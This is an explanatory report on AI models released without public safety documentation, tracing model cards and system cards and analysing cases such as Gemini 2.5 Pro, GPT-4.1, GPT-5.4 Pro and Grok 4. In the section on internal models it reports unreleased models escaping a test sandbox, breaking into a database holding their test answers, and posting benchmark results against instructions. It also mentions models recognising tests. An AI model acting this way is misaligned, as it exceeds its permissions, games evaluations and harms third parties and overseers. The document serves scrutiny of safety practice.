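# AI models released without published safety documentation

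## What a system card is and where it came from

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, covering the safety tests it ran, the measures it took against harmful use and its decision to release. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published one dated September 22, 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model had capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It also reported that the model remained far from replacing Anthropic's research staff, and that external testing supported this. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a program that carries out tasks with software tools) without the extra protections it applies in production, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released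 the model with the biological protections it already used on two earlier models and a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model around its rules).

The major developers usually publish a system card or similar document, but some models come out with a late report, a report on a different version, or none. The system card began as something much smaller.

### The model card of 2019

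*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model should come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses, and the group presented the paper at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They complained that systematic errors in commercial systems came to light only after the systems were in use and had failed someone. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers of electronic components get a datasheet with performance figures under different conditions, but buyers of models got very little information of this kind.

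The proposed card has nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The most important part is the test results, which the developer breaks down by group and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well on women overall and on Black people overall and still do badly on Black women. Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They had seven kinds of reader in mind, among them developers comparing models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. They also allowed for omissions, writing that a company need not reveal proprietary training techniques and that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

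Model cards spread widely. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) calls them an industry norm and notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over two million models, most with some documentation. But *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says that over half of Hugging Face repositories have incomplete documentation. A 2024 analysis of a large number of cards by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a reader worried about safety would turn to first, were often the ones missing.

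### From the model to the system

Both example cards described models with a single job, for which an error rate is the natural measure. But users may ask a large general-purpose language model for a poem, a legal memo or a working computer virus, and a table of error rates by group is of little use for assessing the last of these. Filters, software tools, network access and account checks outside the model also affect what users get.

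Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, compare an AI model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to product. Their account of this history is brief, and they are promoting a card format of their own. They say Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card" for a document much closer to a safety test report.

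The "system" in a system card includes the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes both training that teaches the coding model to decline harmful tasks and product measures such as an isolated workspace and network access that the user can configure. Anthropic released one model as two systems and covered both in a single card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added protections that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant protections lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Readers could not tell from a description of the underlying model alone which of those risks the public faces.

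That card runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. System cards have changed in content as well as length. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, compares the original idea to a nutrition label and complains that leading developers now write mostly about safety tests and withhold details of architecture. It attributes this to competitive pressure. François and colleagues say competition encouraged disclosure, because developers choosing between similar models wanted reliable information and trusted the companies that supplied it. Neither account rests on measurements, and the two are compatible, since a company can tell customers how a model performs and where it fails without telling rivals how to build it.

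A document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider equivalent to system cards. This report therefore uses "safety documentation" to mean any public document, whatever its title, that describes how a developer tested a model's risks and what the developer found.

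### The framework and the confidential report

A system card is easy to confuse with two other documents. A safety framework is a policy that a developer applies to successive models. A confidential report goes to a government body and may never become public.

| Document | Contents | Readers and their purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, test results and known limits of a model | Developers and buyers choosing a model; people its errors affect |
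| System card | Safety tests, safeguards and release decision for a model as deployed | Researchers, journalists and customers judging the risk of a release |
| Safety framework | Which risks the developer tests for, which results count as dangerous, what it then does | Staff deciding on a release; outsiders checking that decision |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Risk findings, sometimes in detail too sensitive to publish | Officials checking compliance or preparing for a threat |

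OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and the tier determines which controls must be in place before the company develops or deploys the model further. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches the High tier if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do so by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

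A published system card states the developer's decision, so outsiders can compare it with the framework and dispute it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts Anthropic's finding that its November 2026 model stayed below the upper biological threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. He rejects Anthropic's finding on how much the model speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and Anthropic had used a sustained doubling as a yardstick in its Opus 5.5 card. METR's estimate is not conclusive because it concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability.

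Confidential reporting matters here mainly because a government can know things about a model that the public does not. Before the limited launch of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI briefed the US government on its plans and on what the models could do. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. A document can also have both public and restricted versions. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted copy of the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

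### The vocabulary of safety testing

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The set of models that qualify changes as newer ones appear, so some laws define the term by a threshold of computing power used in training.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports several. In one, the model had to find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications remotely, without seeing their source code. It succeeded 90% of the time on the 34 of 40 challenges OpenAI managed to run. Another used 108 questions to test whether models could fix serious errors planted in laboratory protocols. All the models scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. Such tests are proxies for what a model could do in the real world. OpenAI noted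 that its simulated computer network had no defenders watching for an intruder, and said that excelling in all three of its cyber tests was necessary but not sufficient for the High tier.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. A low score after little effort is very weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a Linux machine with the usual attack tools installed, ran each challenge 16 times, and used a score that credits the model if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. When deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI also counted refusals as successes, to avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability. In its test of covert influence campaigns for Opus 5.5, Anthropic instead used a variant of the model with reduced safety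 training.

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. Claude Fable 5.2's filters block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and a different Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only inside a tool that scans code for weaknesses.

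Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run them. The developer cannot monitor these users or cut them off, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. For open-weight models, tests of the bare model therefore matter more than any description of the developer's own service.

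An outside evaluation is a test by people who do not work for the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and a group named Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. What evaluators can find depends on what the developer gives them. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing that version was more likely to overstate the released model's research ability than understate it, but a developer could also provide a weaker version.

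### From a finished model to a public release

Developers differ in the details, and the order below is pieced together from several releases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic monitors its models during training and uses that record in its later assessment. Company staff then start using the model, often well before customers do. OpenAI evaluated the behaviour of GPT-6.2 Astra before widening its use inside the company and built a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Internal use carries its own risks, and the public usually learns about it afterwards, if at all.

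The main round of dangerous capability evaluations, along with any outside evaluation, comes before release. The developer then decides how to classify the model under its safety framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership reviewed the cyber results of earlier models and concluded that none had reached the High tier. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass the thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the High tier, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out. Officials can press for changes, as they did over the GPT-5.6 preview, and outside testers can report what they find, but neither group makes the classification.

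The classification determines which safeguards the model needs, and these take time to build and test. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by several weeks to do this, after it became the company's first model to reach Critical, the tier above High, in cybersecurity.

Developers normally publish a system card when they release the model. OpenAI published its preview card for GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, the day the limited preview began, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9. Cards also change after publication. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected health test figures in its GPT-6 Astra card, because it had misconfigured the original runs, and added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It published a separate report on those two, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), when it updated them in October.

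### Untested and undocumented

Publication is the last step in this sequence, and a company can run the tests and act on the results without publishing anything. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a web page of safety results, where it said that it uses the evaluations in its system cards internally as one part of its decisions about deployment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the statement.

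A newly released model can therefore be untested, tested but undocumented, or tested and documented. In the first case, the developer ran no serious safety tests. In the second, the company has test results and may have shared them with outside testers or officials, but hasn't published them. In the third, anyone can read what the developer did and dispute it. Even a carefully tested model is undocumented until its card appears. For example, OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 Astra internally and had test results on file before it released the model on November 17, 2026, the date given in *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

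An untested model and a tested but undocumented one look the same from outside, and criticism of developers often conflates them. Tom's Guide, in its article on the OpenAI page, lists among recent complaints that safety reports came months late or not at all, and that OpenAI employees, according to the Financial Times, had too little time to complete their tests. A company could address the first complaint by publishing files it already has, but publishing a report on time would not address the second if the tests were incomplete.

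## Five ways a release can lack safety documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without one that July. Google told reporters that a report was coming, while xAI did not answer a reporter who asked whether one existed or ever would. In other cases, developers have called a report unnecessary or published one on a slightly different version of the model. These situations are worth distinguishing because outsiders can check different things in each.

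| Kind of absence | Definition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | The developer publishes a report, but only after the public can use the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to April 2025 |
| Report declared unnecessary | The developer says the model does not call for a report | GPT-4.1, April 2025 |
| Report on a related version | The developer has reported on one version and releases another without its own report | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
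| Tests claimed but unpublished | The developer, or someone connected with it, says it ran tests but gives no results | Grok 4, July 2025 |
| No public sign of testing | The developer publishes no results and does not claim to have run tests | Kimi K2.5, early 2026 (tentative) |

A model can move to a different row in the table as its developer says or publishes more. Until a report appears, nobody can tell whether it is late or will never be published.

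### A late report: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model yet, without a safety report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson first said this on April 2, and a week later Google had still published nothing. Google also did not say whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

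Google's six-page safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came in mid-April, three weeks after the model's release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the report "meager". He said it lacked the results of key safety evaluations, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous output like instructions for a bioweapon. Bankston saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all Google users had the model.

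Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said that because Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a "preview", a more detailed technical report would follow when it made the final version fully available. This fits Bankston's second explanation. Gülen (2025) also supports that explanation in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, where he writes that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google's statement doesn't rule out Bankston's first explanation, since a company can run some tests before a release and finish the rest later. The fuller report eventually appeared, and Google refers readers to it in its model card for a sibling model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*.

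Google published a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and the technical report even later. Measuring the delay only up to the first document of any kind will understate it. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks on the web, weeks after first releasing the tool.

### A report declared unnecessary: GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report, because the model was "not a frontier model". It pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report on those two models.

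In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave the rules behind this decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. In a 2023 post on AI governance, OpenAI also said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Because both rules are relative, a developer could release a long series of models, each better than the last but none the best available, without being required to report on any of them.

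Kahn and Nolan objected that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the company's threshold. Without new results, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. The improvement was large in software engineering, at least. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on the SWE-bench Verified test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

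OpenAI has a reasonable answer to this for dangerous capabilities. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at nearly everything and o3 stayed below a threshold, GPT-4.1 probably did too. But a stronger model's results are weak evidence of how readily a weaker one goes along with misuse. SplxAI, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, built a chatbot that acted as a financial adviser and gave it 11 security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model and got better results from GPT-4.1 after spending four to five hours rewriting them. But SplxAI's Dominik Jurinčić noted that many businesses would have kept their old instructions. He thought OpenAI's rule was consistent but made little sense for a model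 the company was advertising as a sort of successor to its most popular model for businesses.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained more narrowly that OpenAI had not said clearly enough that it had backed away from its earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further). He accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, and he preferred a company that dropped a commitment to one that kept it on paper and ignored it. OpenAI had built GPT-4.1 for developers, but later made it available to a much wider public in ChatGPT.

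### A report on a related version: GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the slower, much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"). They argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI's published scores supported part of this. Pro scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, against 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on abstract puzzles, though not on a hard academic exam taken without tools. The claims about biology and cyberattacks were extrapolations from scores like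 these.

They had noticed the gap by accident. While preparing a different evaluation, they mistakenly ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as good as Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for an official score to compare this with, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, 2025, had no system card either.

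Mahajan and the co-author first wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They said OpenAI might have run some internally, but they would bet significant money that these were less comprehensive than the ones for Thinking. After readers replied, they added a prominent correction noting that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro and that others had complained at the time. They also now thought Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it and more computing power at run time, rather than a separate model.

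One reader explained why Pro might not need a second report. On this account, Pro uses the same trained parameters as Thinking, but generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The safety checks on Thinking are supposed to establish that it is safe to release even if a malicious user builds software around it, so they should also cover OpenAI's own software. Users can already get fairly close to Pro by asking Thinking the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. The reader attributed this position to OpenAI based on a statement about o3-pro, though the company had only implied it for later Pro versions.

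How well the argument works depends on how OpenAI scored the original tests. If a model solves a task on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and software that can recognise the successful attempt will turn most of that into a better final answer. A test scored on the best of 12 attempts, like OpenAI's hacking challenges for GPT-5.3-Codex, already includes much of the gain that Pro's method could add. A test that counts one attempt per question would score the same model at 10%. Real attempts are not independent and the software makes mistakes when selecting an answer, so the formula gives an upper limit on the benefit of 12 attempts.

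The reply was that the whole system is what matters. Another reader said that what a badly run model can do is not very important. Mahajan and the co-author noted that OpenAI itself treats Pro as more than Thinking by charging far more for it, listing it separately for developers and announcing it as a separate offering. They also had better evidence from the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI reported that it had also tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, because parallel computing can raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the High threshold.

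OpenAI's practice with GPT-5 suggests a sensible rule. Extra run-time computing needs its own test when the ordinary version is close to a threshold, or when the original tests gave the model much less computing than customers can buy. Otherwise, a paragraph in the existing card explaining why its results carry over would probably be enough. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.4 Pro. The practical danger was probably small. Mahajan and the co-author thought Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing filters also applied to it. They also conceded that "SOTA system" would have been more accurate than "SOTA model", and that the distinction might not matter for catastrophic misuse.

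### Tests claimed but unpublished: Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, and earlier versions had come without published safety tests too, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The best-known criticism came from researchers at two competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said there was no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous capability evaluations, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Barak acknowledged his conflict of interest and said his objection was not about competition.

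Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, responded that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous capability evaluations, but he gave no results. The exchange, which Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, mixed the question of whether xAI had run tests with the question of whether it had published anything about them. Barak's point that xAI had published no information was true whether or not it had run tests. Marks went further, saying that Google and OpenAI, for all their faults, at least did something to assess safety before release and document the findings, and that xAI did not. Hendrycks disputed the claim about assessment but not the one about documentation. He also didn't answer questions Marks had raised elsewhere about which evaluations xAI had run,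 whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

xAI published its first model card on August 20, together with a new safety framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes what was in it. xAI had run some simple tests in biology and chemistry and judged that Grok 4 had strong capabilities in both, so its case for safety rested on filters and on the model's refusals. It also gave results of some cyber tests. Hendrycks's claim became more believable, because xAI plainly had test results by August. A card published in August is much weaker evidence about what xAI had done before the July release.

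The findings also made xAI's earlier failure to publish look worse. If Grok 4 was too dangerous to release without safeguards, it needed them from the first day, but AI Lab Watch says it had no meaningful ones at launch. The site's main complaint about the card was that xAI relied on the safeguards without reporting any serious attempt to break them. This is one hostile reviewer's account, and xAI had not replied to it. Still, the card made Grok 4 a case of a late report.

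### No public sign of testing: Kimi K2.5

In July, Hendrycks's post was the only public sign that Grok 4 had been tested. The last kind of absence, where there is no public sign of testing at all, is the hardest to establish because one overlooked document can disprove it. Developers may put safety results in a technical paper or on a download page, possibly in a language the searcher doesn't read.

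Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, is a tentative example. Mahajan and the co-author were helping to prepare an outside safety evaluation of it when they ran GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake. They said they wanted similar evaluations of every major model without a substantive system card, and that these would be especially useful for Chinese open-weight models. Their remarks show that outside researchers found the public evidence on Kimi K2.5 inadequate, but do not establish whether Moonshot ran any tests or has published results since.

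Whether a report is late or never published matters less for open-weight models. xAI could add filters to Grok 4 after its release, but Moonshot could not add them to copies of Kimi K2.5 that people had already downloaded.

### Previews and limited releases

It makes sense to count a model as released once people outside the company can use it for their own purposes, whatever the developer calls it. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 and its report was late. Google defended itself partly by calling the model a preview, but it was making that preview widely available to American college students. Developers can also report on previews, as OpenAI did with its preview card for GPT-5.6.

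Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to classify. Google presented it on May 19, 2026, promised it for June, and then missed three deadlines, according to Tom's Guide's *Google : son IA la plus puissante a 3 mois de retard* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg investigation. The reported reasons were weak coding, persistent hallucinations and trouble with multi-step tasks. Punto Informatico's *Google lancia Gemini 3.6 Flash, che fine ha fatto Gemini 3.5 Pro?* notes that Google said in May it was using the model internally. In July, Google was still testing it with partners. In October, United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* that Google had shelved it.

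Gemini 3.5 Pro probably never reached the point where a public report was due, because partners who try out an unfinished model for its developer are closer to testers than to customers. Google had announced the model with a date, but that alone is not a reason to list it among undocumented releases.

Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, to governments and partners because of the potential risks, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. If those partners use it to search their own software for vulnerabilities, Google has released it, though only to a few users. There may be good reasons to keep some test results from the public, but the small number of users doesn't by itself remove the need for a report.

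### Fine-tuned variants and successors

Developers often release several versions of a model a year, and repeating every expensive test for each small change would be wasteful. In April 2025, Google said it would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they come from.

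Google released Gemini 3 Flash, part of its faster and cheaper Flash line, in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which is more capable. Relying on the stronger model's tests is a sound shortcut for assessing dangerous capabilities, for the same reason that o3's results gave some reassurance about GPT-4.1.

*Model Drop*, from the newsletter Handy AI, claimed that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 without a safety card, but Google has a model card for it dated that month. Google may have published the card shortly after the launch, or the newsletter may have missed it. The newsletter also complained that Google had not disclosed the model's "Preparedness Framework classifications". That framework belongs to OpenAI, so the newsletter may not have checked very carefully.

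Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports new test results on ordinary harmful content, but for the most serious dangers it relies on an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds in Google's safety framework. Google said that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach them either, because it had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. Google ran extra tests only in cybersecurity, where earlier models had set off an early warning. It reported that 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level but gave no numbers.

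Google repeated this reasoning in July for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), although the newer model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every performance benchmark in Google's own comparison. 3.6 Flash scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, and 63.9% to 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering. Results for 3.1 Pro therefore don't set an upper limit on what 3.6 Flash can do. Automated AI research is one of the dangers in Google's framework, so a 21-point improvement in machine learning engineering at least calls for an explanation. Google referred to its own assessments but did not publish them in the card.

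In August Google evaluated the next model directly instead of relying on another model's results. It used its April 2026 framework, summarised the findings in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and published a separate report. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold, a warning level below them, for both cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google also found the model better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognising when it was being tested. These results don't prove that 3.6 Flash had the same abilities, but they show how much more readers learn from a direct evaluation.

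A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) returns to inference from an earlier model's tests, this time those of 3.7 Flash. That is easier to accept because 3.7 Flash was the immediate predecessor and Google had evaluated it only weeks before. Even so, the tests Google did run on 3.8 Flash showed that violations of its safety policies in languages other than English had risen by 5.4 percentage points. Google's next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, came with a full evaluation of its own in October. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card had 14 pages and the safety report 217, though he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

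Like GPT-5.4 Pro, the Flash models without their own full evaluation were covered by reports on a related version, but Google handled this better than OpenAI did. Google named the model it had tested and explained why it thought the results also applied to the Flash models, so readers could check that explanation against the benchmark scores and see that it was weak.

### Changes after release

A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so even a complete report may soon describe an older version. After releasing Grok 4, xAI found that the model searched the web for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and that when a user asked for its surname, it picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The company changed the model's standing instructions and published the details, so anyone who had tested Grok 4 earlier could at least see that it had changed.

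Other changes came without an announcement. After xAI published the model card describing Grok 4's safeguards, AI Lab Watch saw the model answer a dangerous request. About a week later, it noticed that Grok 4 had begun to block some dangerous requests. According to the first version of the model card, the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and found that, without safeguards, it posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. xAI removed this passage on August 21 or 22 but left the card's "last updated" date at August 20. It kept the claim that third-party testing had found Grok 4's cyber abilities to be below those of a human professional, but no longer named the third party. AI Lab Watch did not know why xAI removed the passage.

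If a developer changes a model without announcing it, the published report describes only a related version, and outsiders may have no way of knowing. They can more easily detect unannounced changes to the report itself, provided someone has saved a copy. OpenAI followed better practice when it openly explained its correction to the GPT-6 Astra card.

### Models used only inside the company

Two incidents at OpenAI in July 2026 involved models or versions that the public could not use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers to their test. A day before disclosing this, OpenAI said it had pulled back another unreleased model over safety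 concerns. That model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, accessed the internet and posted them publicly.

None of the five kinds of absence applies to the incident that harmed Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the versions involved. GPT-5.6 Sol did have a system card, but it covered the public version, which had guardrails that the version in the incident lacked. Adler, who now works on standards for controlling AI, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

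## What the documentation should contain before release

To use a safety report, readers need to know exactly which version of a model it covers, as the GPT-5.6 Sol incident showed. They also need to know what the developer looked for, what it found, and why it decided to release the model given those findings.

No single standard covers everything the documentation should contain, but three proposals each cover a part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) details how to report chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are tests made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a template for describing who ran an evaluation and under what conditions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all the test results for one model. Together with a few other proposals, they suggest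 a list of ten items.

### The model, its uses and its risks

The report should identify the exact version the developer tested and explain how it differs from the version it released. A developer may run its main tests on an early version, which is often less capable than the finished one. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to give at least a rough estimate of the difference and to state which safeguards were active in each test. Results without safeguards show what someone could get from the model after a successful jailbreak, and results with safeguards show how much the safeguards help. A report should give both, because the version without safeguards doesn't always score higher. OpenAI's o1, for example, did better on two chemistry and biology tests with its safety measures in place.

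A statement of intended use helps customers work out whether the developer tested the model for anything like their own purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would also include a statement of scope, listing known problems the developer cannot or will not fix. Readers also need to know how much of the intended use the tests covered. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba announced that it had trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on 119 languages. Dhar and colleagues had to go through the benchmarks Alibaba cited to find out which languages the tests covered, and they counted 63. A statement of intended use has little bearing on deliberate misuse, because criminals will ignore it.

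The documentation should next list the risks the developer considered, including those it decided not to test. For each risk it did test, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a threat model, which is a short account of who might cause harm, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests four broad categories of risk for outside auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of or tampering with the model or its users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Readers can compare a developer's list with one like this to see what is missing. If the developer left a risk out on purpose, a sentence explaining why is enough to show that it was not an oversight.

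### The tests

Developers usually test a model's capabilities with benchmarks, and they also use red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. These studies can come closer to the real threat than benchmarks, but volunteers may have to grow a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, and a study lasting a few days can't show what a novice might learn in months. The report should identify which tests the developer relied on in its release decision and which were only background. Otherwise readers may be reassured by good scores that had no influence on that decision.

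Capability tests show what a model can do when asked, while tests of its conduct look for things it does unasked, such as deceiving its user, or posting its benchmark results online against instructions, as one of OpenAI's unreleased models did. Staufer and colleagues think conduct tests need a stronger justification than others because they often measure a stand-in for the behaviour that matters. The report should include the scenario, the exact instructions and how many of the runs went wrong. The instructions matter because deception is less worrying when the tester told the model to reach a goal at any cost than when it happens during routine office work. The report should also include whether the model seemed to recognise the test, since good behaviour is then weaker evidence about ordinary use.

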